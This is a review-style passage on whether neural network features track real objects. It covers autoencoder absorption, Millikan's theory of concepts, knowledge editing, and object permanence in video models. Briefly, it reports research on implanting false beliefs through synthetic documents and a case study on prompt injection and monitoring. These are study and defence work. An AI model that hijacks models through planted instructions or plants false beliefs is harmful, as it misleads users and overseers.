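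By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the map. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the activations about nine times in ten, even for the weakest network. But they did much worse on the taxi version of the Othello test, which checks whether a network treats two routes to the same intersection alike when the destination is the same. The network trained on shortest routes passed in about a tenth of cases, and the one trained on random walks passed in about half.

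The researchers also forced the networks to take detours. When detours occurred at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds for the network trained on shortest routes. It fell much less for the network trained on random walks. The researchers then reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's routes. The map included nonexistent streets that would have had to pass over other streets.

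One reply is that the training data was at fault. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, but random walks do, which explains why the third network coped. Another is that the standard is too strict, since someone can be wrong about many side streets and still know where Times Square is. *World Modeling in Transformers* also later used a linear probe to recover an almost perfect map from a network's activations.

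A feature for an intersection can be accurate nearly all the time even if the rest of the network doesn't rely on it consistently. The failures on detours are therefore evidence against the model, specifically against the claim that it navigates by a coherent map. They are evidence against the feature only if the feature itself is wrong on a detour, which a researcher could check by reading the probe at each turn. The problems with autoencoders don't apply here, since nobody used one. A comparable test for the Golden Gate Bridge would use a question that people seldom write about, such as whether a driver crossing it northwards at sunset has the sun on the left.

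### Orbits and the law of gravity

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked the same question about physics, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets moving around stars in a large number of solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions, which it did very accurately. Newton used the law of gravity to explain such paths:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had learned something like this law, it should need only a little further training to predict the forces as well. The researchers gave it that training, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The formulas made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

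In one stress test, networks that had learned Othello were then trained briefly on a new task. Afterward, they tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even when the discs were different. This is a problem for the claim that the networks' features track the discs, because the networks seemed to build on the list of legal moves instead when learning the new task.

The orbit result has an obvious alternative explanation. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. A network that fits an ellipse to a planet's earlier positions can predict the next one without computing any force. Its failure on the new task then shows that it hasn't learned Newton's explanation, but it may still represent the orbit as an ellipse. Further training is also an indirect test of a network's features, since it shows which are easiest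 to reuse and can miss others that are present.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). They trained similar networks to predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a fixed set of tokens, and they added noise to the earlier positions. These networks represented the planets' ellipses. When the researchers also limited the network's input to the last few positions, too few to fit an ellipse, it represented forces.

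The planets obeyed the same law in both cases, so what a network represents depends on how people train it as well as on the world that produced its data. If a network fails to predict forces, that rules out the name "gravitational force" for its features, but not "position of the planet" or "shape of the orbit", which need separate tests.

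## What splitting and updating features show about refinability

Someone who has seen the Golden Gate Bridge once can go on learning about it for years. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, builds a theory of concepts on this fact. She uses the word "substance" for anything about which you can learn something in one encounter that will still hold, non-accidentally, in the next. A person, milk and cats are all substances in this sense. If you discover that Xavier knows Greek, he will still know it next week, but if you find him asleep, you can't infer that he will be asleep then. You can't learn anything comparable about "the red square" beyond what is true of red things and of squares.

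Remembering what you know about a thing is useful because the thing never shows all its properties at once. You can't see that sugar is sweet, for example. But this also makes the thing hard to recognise, since it may show different properties next time. For Millikan, the core of having a concept is therefore the ability to re-identify something, so that new information about it is stored with the old. In her caricature, a hungry person stores "yogurt is good to eat" under a mental heart symbol and "there is yogurt in the refrigerator" under a mental diamond symbol. Both beliefs are true, but the person stays hungry because nothing connects the two symbols.

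The ability doesn't have to be perfect. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home without his beard and she insisted that he was "Uncle Albert". Millikan denies that the name referred to both men. The child had only partly learned to recognise them. This avoids the disjunction problem if we can say what the name did refer to. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) answers that a person's idea is about whatever they have been using it to collect information about. An idea that mixes up several things is "equivocal", like the idea of weight before people distinguished it from mass. Ideas are "redundant" if they store information about one thing separately, as the ideas of the morning star and the evening star did.

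If a feature tracks the bridge, it should be possible to add detail without changing what the feature tracks. A researcher can add detail by training a larger dictionary on the same activations, which describes the network more finely without changing it. The network itself gains detail when it learns a new fact. Millikan's argument is about learning, but most of the evidence on features comes from larger dictionaries.

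### Splitting and absorption

In the simplest kind of split, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using an easily checked target, the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If the second feature makes the probe much more accurate, the two features have probably divided the target between them. This kind of split does little harm, because a researcher can find both features and combine them.

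Absorption is harder to notice. Take p as the direction for "starts with S" and c as the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. For most words that start with S the activation is p, and for "short" it is p + c. A dictionary with the elements p and c reconstructs both exactly, but "short" needs both elements at strength 1, so the penalty on total strength is 2. Now replace the second element with (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1, and compute the strengths like this:

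f₁ = max(0, (p − c)·x)
f₂ = max(0, √2 c·x)

An ordinary S word still gives f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0. For "short", f₁ is 0 and f₂ is √2, which reconstructs p + c exactly with a penalty of only 1.41. Because training lowers the penalty, it tends to produce this second dictionary. The "starts with S" element now fires for words that start with S, except "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, absorption appeared as in the example, and the two unrelated directions were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

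The researchers then found the same thing in Gemma. One feature detected words starting with "S" fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct with the share of the right cases it catches). But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe could read its first letter from the activations. A feature for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the right letter. After the researchers removed the part of it that lay along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

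Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, several hundred in all, and changing the size or the number of active elements did not eliminate it. This is a problem for names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", because someone who checks only the texts on which a feature fires will never see the texts where it should fire but doesn't. A larger dictionary might have a separate feature for the bridge's painters that also encodes the bridge's presence, leaving the main feature inactive on a passage about repainting the bridge. This would look like a failure to track the bridge, even though the network had still represented it.

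### When a split cuts across its target

Together, the features for "l" and "L" cover the words that start with that letter, and they divide this target by case, a real difference in how people write the letter. The split between "short" and other S words has nothing to do with first letters, since they all start with S. That split therefore cuts across the target, and the leftover feature tracks S words except "short", a category nobody would have thought to name.

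Some splits instead show that the original feature never had a single target. Peng and colleagues describe a feature in a dictionary of 4,096 elements that fires for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the question of whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, the robots of the *Transformers* films. A dictionary 32 times as large has separate features for these. In Millikan's terms, the original feature was equivocal, and refining it corrected a mistake in the description.

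To tell good splits from bad ones without knowing the right answer, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, list what a general "parent" feature and its more specific "children" should do. Their example is a parent for tennis with children for tennis rackets and tennis serves. Some requirements concern meaning: each child should be more specific than the parent, and the children should resemble each other. The rest concern when the features fire:

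- if the racket feature is active, the tennis feature should be active too;
- when both are active, the tennis feature should usually be at least as strong;
- if the tennis feature is active, at least one of its children often should be;
- when a child is active, the tennis feature should get stronger as the child does.

The first requirement is easy to measure as P(parent active | child active). This should be close to 1, but in Gemma the parent feature "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short", which its child feature detects. The last requirement detects a milder form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. Grandien and colleagues applied their measures to autoencoders trained on images and found that the features usually provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that both forms of absorption systematically damaged them.

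These requirements suit kinds better than individuals. A feature for the bridge's toll plaza should pass as a child of the bridge feature, because texts about the plaza are also about the bridge. But it would also pass if both features tracked topics, and a feature for a replica's toll plaza would pass if the parent responded to the replica. The requirements can therefore show that a split went wrong, but passing them all doesn't establish that the pieces belong to one object.

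### Looking for units that don't split

If every feature eventually splits, which target a feature tracks may depend on when the researcher stops enlarging the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) casts doubt on some researchers' hope that dictionaries would converge on a complete list of features that can't be divided further. One test inserts elements from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some represent the same information as existing elements, but others improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The other test trains a new autoencoder on the directions of an existing dictionary's elements. Many of these elements are combinations of elements from a smaller dictionary, so they can be divided further.

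Suppose the bridge feature decomposed in this way into "suspension bridge", "San Francisco" and "tourist attraction". It would then amount to a description, and a second famous suspension bridge in the same city would fit it just as well. Millikan would reply that people can use a description to recognise a thing without the description determining what their idea is about. They recognise family members by voice, handwriting and footsteps, none of which defines who the person is. This reply applies to the bridge feature only if the network uses the feature to collect facts about one particular bridge, and a decomposition can't show whether it does.

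Peng and colleagues think that basic units do exist, and that researchers have mostly looked at dictionaries too small or too restricted to show them. Their example has three "atomic" features, one each for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has room for one element, it learns a blend that fires for every pet. With room for two, the best choice is "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and the general pet feature disappears. With room for three, it can return. They call this mesoscale splitting, because general features should disappear only in medium-sized dictionaries.

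They looked for it in features for words that begin with "a". The table shows how often the best such feature in each dictionary fired, for four different second letters:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the missing words. The gap closed when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active elements per text as the largest one, so the limit on active elements may explain the gap better than dictionary size does. In their tests on hierarchies of places and of species, recovery was on average best at every level in the two largest dictionaries, which had about 65,000 and 131,000 elements.

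This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, for whom changing the size and sparsity was not enough. Part of the disagreement comes down to an assumption about strengths. Call the strengths of a parent and child zₚ and z_c, and their directions aₚ and a_c. For any number λ,

zₚaₚ + z_ca_c = (zₚ + λz_c)aₚ + z_c(a_c − λaₚ)

so a dictionary can move some of the parent into the child without losing anything. If both strengths are always 1, as in the simulation with four directions, λ = −1 gives the parent a strength of 0 and gives the child the direction a_c + aₚ. That is absorption. With λ = −0.5 the parent would stay on at half strength, as in the soft form. But a strength can't be negative, so a negative λ works only if there is a limit to how many times stronger than the parent the child can be. For λ = −0.5, the limit is twice as strong. Peng and colleagues assume that there is no such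 limit, which rules out every negative λ. Directions can then still vary between dictionaries, but a parent fires whenever it should.

Peng and colleagues' evidence for their theory is suggestive at best for individual objects. It comes from two embedding models, and the "atoms" into which they break a small dictionary's elements are simply the elements of their largest dictionary. Leask treats smaller dictionaries as more basic and gets the opposite picture. Peng and colleagues also extracted hierarchies from features that fire together, including one that runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane and another from food to potatoes to hash browns. Hash browns are a kind of potato dish, whereas Coltrane is a person who played jazz, and firing together doesn't distinguish between these relations.

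The Golden Gate Bridge feature may lie so close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio because each of these directions contains a share of a common atom for the area. On this explanation, the directions share the atom because Anthropic's penalty let too few elements be active at once, and a less restricted dictionary should separate the place from the things in it. The explanation can be tested, because it predicts that related directions will move apart. As expected, the median cosine among features for two-letter beginnings fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the dictionary grew from about 33,000 to 131,000 elements. If the same holds for Claude 3 Sonnet, the published bridge feature is partly a San Francisco feature, and clamping it amplified the model's representation of the city as well as the bridge.

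### Targets without natural joints

Temperatures, colours and dates vary continuously, so there is no obvious place to split them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges such values along curved shapes, or manifolds, in activation space, with similar values close together. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop. When the researchers moved an activation along the path between two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly.

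A dictionary can represent a curve in two ways. A few elements can always fire together, with their strengths giving the position on the curve, or each element can cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, covering some stretches with many overlapping elements and dividing others more finely than necessary. An element that fires between 18 and 23 degrees is still about temperature, but its limits depend on how training happened to divide the curve, and another run could divide it differently. This is one explanation of why features often fail to recur across seeds.

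Place names may have the same problem, since language models arrange them roughly as on a map. A feature that seems to represent one landmark might instead respond to its whole neighbourhood. A researcher could check by plotting the feature's activation against distance from the landmark. A smooth decline would suggest that it covers the neighbourhood. If the landmark is a bridge, and the feature activates strongly for it but hardly at all for a café beside its southern end, that would suggest that the feature tracks the bridge itself. Writers mention the bridge far more often than the café, so the test would need similarly detailed texts about both.

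Tiling may also keep a dictionary from ever reaching rare objects. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many elements nᵢ to spend on each feature i of the network, so as to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains after spending nᵢ elements on it. An ordinary feature needs only one element, so a bigger dictionary just moves on to rarer features. A curve can keep absorbing elements, because each extra tile lowers the loss a little. If the curve is common enough, those small gains can exceed the gain from covering something rare for the first time. In one simulation with a single curve of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million elements found only 3 million features.

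Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the position on the curve, the autoencoders stopped adding tiles early, and that may be closer to what networks do. For now, if even an enormous dictionary has no feature for some minor bridge, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

### Whether features are the network's own units

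None of these results rules out a more basic objection, that dictionary elements describe the network's activations but aren't the parts it computes with. For example, a network might represent a structure's city and its type separately. A sparse dictionary could use fewer active elements by having one for each combination, such as "bridge in San Francisco" and "tower in London". A researcher might name the first after the Golden Gate Bridge, but it would fire just as strongly for the Bay Bridge, which also ends in San Francisco. No part of the network would process the combination as a single item. A dictionary with an element for every training example could even reconstruct those activations perfectly without explaining anything about how the network computes.

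One reply is that dividing inputs into cases is useful even if the network doesn't divide them that way. Software testers, for example, routinely check one input from each group that the program should handle alike. Some knowledge also probably consists of separate items. A network can't infer from a general rule that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange, so it has to store that fact in some connection with this bridge.

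Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer a more pragmatic reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that autoencoders do badly when researchers already know which concept they want. In one comparison across 113 detection tasks, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In another, asking a model to bring up a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, worked better than amplifying a feature. They argue that autoencoders are still valuable for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline.

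That is a good reason to keep using autoencoders and to treat a feature's name as a hypothesis worth testing. But it doesn't show that the feature is refinable in Millikan's sense. If the network doesn't use the feature as a unit, there is no reason to expect new facts about the bridge to become linked to it.

### Teaching the network a new fact

If a model learns that the city has painted the bridge grey, it should say "grey" whether someone asks about the bridge by name or as the bridge between San Francisco and Marin County. It should also stop recommending the bridge to someone who wants to photograph an orange landmark. Its answers about the bridge's length and toll should stay the same.

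Researchers have tested such consequences most directly in work on knowledge editing, which changes some of a model's weights to replace one fact. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to measure what they called ripple effects. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for example, the model should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods they tested often changed the fact but not what follows from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights worked better.

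Ordinary training can leave gaps too. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The researchers called this failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B" the reversal curse. It seemed to affect facts about real people as well. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The celebrity result is weaker evidence, because people write who a celebrity's parent is far more often than who that parent's child is, and the model may just have seen one order more often.

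Although this case closely resembles the heart and the diamond, the models could connect the two directions when the statement was in the prompt, so they could match the question and the statement to the same work. They couldn't get from the work to a fact that training had stored with the composer. A single feature for *Abyssal Melodies* might be active in both cases and still not lead to his name. The reversal curse is therefore evidence that a model may be able to retrieve a fact from only one of the things it links, and weaker evidence that the model has two separate representations of the same thing.

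In a more encouraging experiment from 2024, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The models could sometimes identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, although no training example named it. This is re-identification much as Millikan describes it, because the models connected new facts learned under the code with what they had already learned under the name "Paris". The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

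How well a model applies a new fact to related questions depends heavily on how the fact is taught. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that models usually handled reversals and simple deductions more flexibly when the information was in the prompt than when they were trained further on it. Adding the deductions to the training data narrowed the difference. The same year, Slocum and colleagues compared ways of implanting false facts and found that editing particular weights gave shallow results. Models trained on many invented documents that treated the fact as true often used it in estimates several steps removed from it, maintained it when challenged directly, and represented it like genuine knowledge when probed. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

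Training could produce the same spread without any shared representation if the documents covered each consequence separately. To test for a shared representation, researchers could train the model on documents that say the bridge is grey but identify it only by description, then check whether the model says that the Golden Gate Bridge is grey. They could then suppress the bridge feature and ask again. If the model could no longer give the new colour, the toll or the location, but still remembered what it knew about other landmarks, the new fact would be stored with the old ones in a part of the network that depends on that feature.

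## What studies over time show about tracking the same object

A network can learn facts about the Golden Gate Bridge without tracking its movements, because the bridge stays put and keeps its name. Coins, cups and balls move around and usually have no names of their own. You have to know where a coin has been to recognise it after it is shuffled among others, since it may look just like them. Research on how people do this gives a standard for neural networks.

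In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, Pylyshyn (2001) argues that vision can't pick out objects by description alone, because any description fits an unlimited number of things and an object can change all its visible properties and still be the same object. He proposes that the visual system has a few "visual indexes", which work like the word "that". An index attaches to something in view without classifying it, and stays attached while the thing moves and changes. People can follow about four or five objects at once this way.

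In 1992, Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs briefly showed people letters inside moving boxes. People respond faster to a letter they have already seen, and this advantage moved with the box rather than staying where the letter had appeared. The temporary record that holds such information about a moving object is called an object file.

The movement was essential because it separated the objects from their locations. Pylyshyn discusses earlier studies in which the objects never moved. Their results seemed to show that people store an object's shape and colour by its location, but they fit equally well with storage by object. Tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature have the same weakness. The bridge stays in one place, so the tests can't distinguish a feature that tracks the bridge from one that tracks its site.

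Object files also survive when the object is completely hidden, according to Peters and Kriegeskorte in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*. If something passes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, or even as a different kind of thing, people may still see a single object. This is the tunnel effect, and it is stronger when the two appearances are similar. Vision evidently relies a good deal on a continuous path, so a swap behind the screen could fool it. It would be unfair to demand more of a network than of human vision, so the standard is that information about an object stays linked to that object through movement, changes of appearance and short disappearances.

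Pylyshyn notes that a purely causal link, such as an index, can't misperceive its object, because it doesn't represent the object as anything in particular. If an index slips from one coin to an identical one, the mistake shows up only when the person applies what they know about the first coin to the second. Similarly, a network's "coin" feature could stay active while the network mixed up two coins. To find out whether the network tracks one of the coins, researchers have to check which coin it links to each piece of information.

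### Objects moved between boxes

In 2023 Kim and Schuster gave language models short texts that listed what some boxes contained and then described changes, such as moving an object from one box to another. The model had to complete a sentence about what a box now contained. A model that repeats the opening list will be right about any unchanged box, so Kim and Schuster looked separately at boxes whose contents had changed. Of the models they tested without further training, only those in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series had real success with the changed boxes. Those models are long out of date, and researchers have since turned to studying how models keep track of such changes.

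A language model computes activations for each token and never changes them afterward. Once it has processed "the coin is in box 1", its activations for those words stay the same even if the text later says the coin has moved. The model must therefore represent the new location in its activations at a later token, or work it out from earlier activations when a question comes.

Suppose there are three boxes, and each instruction swaps the contents of two of them:

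| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | key | ring |
| Swap 1 and 2 | key | coin | ring |
| Swap 2 and 3 | key | ring | coin |
| Swap 1 and 2 | ring | key | coin |
| Swap 2 and 3 | ring | coin | key |

A person would probably follow the coin down the table one line at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas studied language models that they had trained on problems of this kind, and reported in 2025 that the models learned one of two other methods. In one of them, the model combines the instructions before applying them. For the example, that would go as follows:

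1. Combine the first two swaps into one rule. Whatever was in box 1 goes to box 3, whatever was in box 2 goes to box 1, and whatever was in box 3 goes to box 2.
2. Combine the last two swaps. They are the same pair of swaps, so they give the same rule.
3. Combine the two rules. Box 1 now goes to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.
4. Apply the result to the start. The coin was in box 1, so it is now in box 2.

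Each round of combining halves the number of rules, so eight swaps take three rounds and sixteen take four. This suits a network with a limited number of layers. But the rules in steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the coin, and would be the same if box 1 had held a different object. A researcher looking for a feature that follows the coin from box to box might find nothing, even though the model gives the right answer.

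In the other method, the model first checks whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, but only three of these are possible after an even number of swaps, and only the other three after an odd number. The check therefore rules out half the arrangements without following any object. The model then combines instructions to choose among the rest.

Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave a large Llama 3 model stories, written in ordinary sentences, in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model gives each character, container and drink an internal label that marks whether it came first or second. At the word "beer", it brings together the labels for Bob and the bottle. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle,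 the model finds where those labels match, retrieves the drink's label, and uses that to retrieve the word "beer". The researchers tested this account by copying activations from one story to another and checking that the answer changed as predicted.

In both studies, the model stores partial results as it reads and computes the answer from them, rather than keeping a single record of an object and updating it. These findings may not apply to a general-purpose model that reads about moves in ordinary prose, because Li and colleagues trained their models specifically on swaps, and nobody in Prakash and colleagues' stories moves a drink between containers.

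Like visual indexes, order labels pick out a thing without describing it. But a visual index is attached to an object, while an order label is attached to a position in the text. If the story introduced Carla before Bob, their labels would change even though they are the same people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that these labels become unreliable for items in the middle of a long list, where models rely more on the words themselves.

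A model that recomputes an object's location may still be tracking the object, provided the result depends on the object's history. A good test would put identical coins in boxes 1 and 3, say that Ann scratched the one in box 1, and then describe the swaps. A model that correctly locates the scratched coin has kept the scratch linked to the right coin, as an object file does. Varying the order in which the text mentions the coins would check that the model isn't just following whichever is mentioned first.

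### Features that persist through a text

An ordinary sparse autoencoder handles each token separately. A feature for the coin might therefore be active at the word "coin" and silent for the next three sentences, even if they are all about it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, added a memory to each feature:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's activation at token t, and hₜ is a running state that the autoencoder uses in its reconstruction. Training sets λ separately for each feature, up to a maximum of 0.999. If the feature doesn't activate again, its state halves in about 7 tokens when λ is 0.9 and about 690 when λ is 0.999. A feature gets a high λ if carrying its state forward helps reconstruct later activations.

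Luo and colleagues first found that, in two small language models, later activations kept pointing partly in an ordinary feature's direction after that feature had been active. This effect faded faster in a control text made of sentences from different documents, so it depends partly on the text staying on the same subject.

Most features in the new autoencoders were fast. The slow ones held information about context, and a probe using only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen for that purpose. Luo and colleagues also did a case study on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text to hijack a model. They found that slow features retained signs of the attack over long passages and affected a monitoring model's judgement.

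That is useful for monitoring, but following a topic is different from tracking an object. Suppose a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge turns to the Bay Bridge for a page and then returns. A slow feature for bridges would stay active throughout and wouldn't distinguish the two. A slow feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would fade during the digression at a rate that λ fixes in advance, whether or not the passage was going to return to that bridge. The autoencoder also computes the feature's running state itself, and the language model may have no equivalent. To test for tracking of an individual object, researchers would need a passage that alternates between two similar bridges, where they could check that each new fact changes the model's predictions about the right one.

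### Hidden objects in video

Text usually makes clear which object is meant, but a video model has to work this out from the frames, even when an object goes out of sight. Researchers test this with a method from infant studies. Infants tend to look longer at events that shouldn't be possible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out.

A large prediction error in a network is the equivalent of looking longer. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used this measure to test V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into activations, and a predictor, which fills in the activations for missing parts. The researchers had it predict the next frames of two nearly identical videos, only one of which was physically possible. The model passed if its prediction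 error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

The main version of V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, and 66% and 62% on two others. A smaller version averaged 86%, 71% and 72% on the object permanence items in the three benchmarks, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. On a private set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online. These are best-case scores, because Garrido and colleagues chose the amount of preceding video that gave each model its highest score.

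The scenes in IntPhys are very simple. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a harder test with realistic scenes, longer disappearances and, in some videos, a moving camera. These are the results for object permanence:

| | Fixed camera | Moving camera |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99% |
| V-JEPA | 63% | 68% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 60% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 59% |
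| Cosmos 4B | 52% | 41% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

The models' scores are again the best of several settings, and Bordes and colleagues warn that the groups of videos are small. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) instead used probes on the internal activations of several video generators and encoders, and none scored much above 68% on any of the benchmark's four kinds of physics.

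A low prediction error doesn't show that the model represents the hidden object, though. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for the object directly in V-JEPA 2. They made pairs of simple videos in which a ball either keeps moving or vanishes, and hid the ball's path from the model from that moment on. The predictor filled in the hidden region, and they compared its prediction, z, with the encoder's activations for the two full videos:

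e = (‖z − z_absent‖ − ‖z − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the video in which the ball is still there. For the middle-sized of three versions, e was positive in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared and in none about a quarter of a second later. Results were better for a stationary ball, with e positive in 41% of scenes on average, but copying the last view of the ball would have scored at least 97%.

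The encoder did much better than the predictor. When a box closed over the ball and moved off, a linear probe on the encoder's activations could still detect whether the box contained a ball, with at least 91% accuracy, for three and a half seconds. The same probe detected the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs half a second after the box had closed, so the predictor barely used the information available from the encoder.

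"Lost" slightly overstates the result, because the predictions always stayed somewhat closer to the ball's presence than they did when no ball had ever appeared. The amount of visible background also mattered. When the researchers hid 90% of it, as in the model's original training, the middle-sized version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it almost at once. All these scenes were artificial, and the main results concern one family of models.

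The study also gives good reason to doubt the benchmark. Further training on various artificial scenes raised the predictor's IntPhys score from 84% to between 88% and 92%, but its predictions still lost a ball inside a box. Training on scenes with containers raised the score to 93%, and the predictions then kept the ball every time. However, the predictor now tended to predict a hidden ball for more than a second even when the end of the clip showed that the ball had gone, so its strong expectation about balls depended too little on the actual ball.

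A predictor trained on clips of real hands had a similar problem. It still predicted a coin when the hand reopened, even if the coin had disappeared before the hand closed. Xie and Alanwar corrected this by also training the encoder and including clips in which the coin disappears early. The new model distinguished the cases correctly on a small number of unseen clips, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

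Their most useful control tests whether the model tracks which place the object is in. They tested Cosmos, which predicts the next part of a video from the earlier parts, on a ball inside a box that moves and then opens. Compared with a box that had never held a ball, Cosmos favoured the ball's reappearance by 20.1 nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). This advantage disappeared when they compared it instead with scenes where a ball left the picture just as the box closed, so Cosmos had predicted a ball somewhere in the scene without linking it specifically to that box. When the box stayed still, an advantage of 20.7 nats remained even against this stricter control.

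Video generators make visible mistakes of the same kind. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 generators the first half of a clip and asked for the rest. Twenty people compared the results in pairs, judging natural motion and fit with the description as well as permanence. The study therefore ranks the generators but has no scores that can be compared with human performance or chance. The individual failures are more informative. For example, when three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth.

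In another clip, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one. Seedance 2.5 correctly turned the table halfway round, but then lifted the wrong cup, the one now at the front. Only their history distinguishes the cups, so the clip tests whether a model tracks an individual object. Seedance connected the ball with a place, whereas people in the experiment with letters connected the letter with its box. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million clips of the same types of scene lifted the right cup. Given what container training did to V-JEPA 2, it would be useful to test whether this model also succeeds in a kind of scene it has never seen.

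Before a system can follow an object, it has to separate the object from its surroundings. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, do this with simulated pokes. Their model predicts how the pixels in an image would move if something pushed one point in a given direction, and they group the pixels that move the same way over several pokes. These groups matched hand-marked objects better than those from SAM2, a segmentation system that learned from human labels, with an average overlap of 0.68 against 0.62. The method can therefore determine what counts as one object without naming it. But the model learned from pairs of frames at most a second apart, and the method finds an object at only one moment, so these results don't show whether the model could find the same object again later.

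### Features followed through training

A network's features also form and change during training. Researchers can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. To find when a feature for the bridge first appeared, they need a rule for deciding whether a feature in one checkpoint is the same as a feature in another.

One way to identify the same feature at different checkpoints is to match features that point in similar directions, as in the comparisons between autoencoders with different seeds. But training may rotate the whole activation space, so a feature could change direction and still serve the same function. Xu and colleagues (2024) instead train an autoencoder on one checkpoint, use it to initialize the autoencoder for the next checkpoint, and treat each element as a continuation of the one it was initialized from.

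Others train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several checkpoints at once. For the activations x at checkpoint t,

xₜ ≈ bₜ + f₁d₁,ₜ + f₂d₂,ₜ + … + fₙdₙ,ₜ

Each element has one strength, fᵢ, for a given input, but a separate direction, dᵢ,ₜ, in each checkpoint. If that direction has almost no length early in training and grows later, the feature formed in between. Ge and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found that most features start to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex ones appear later.

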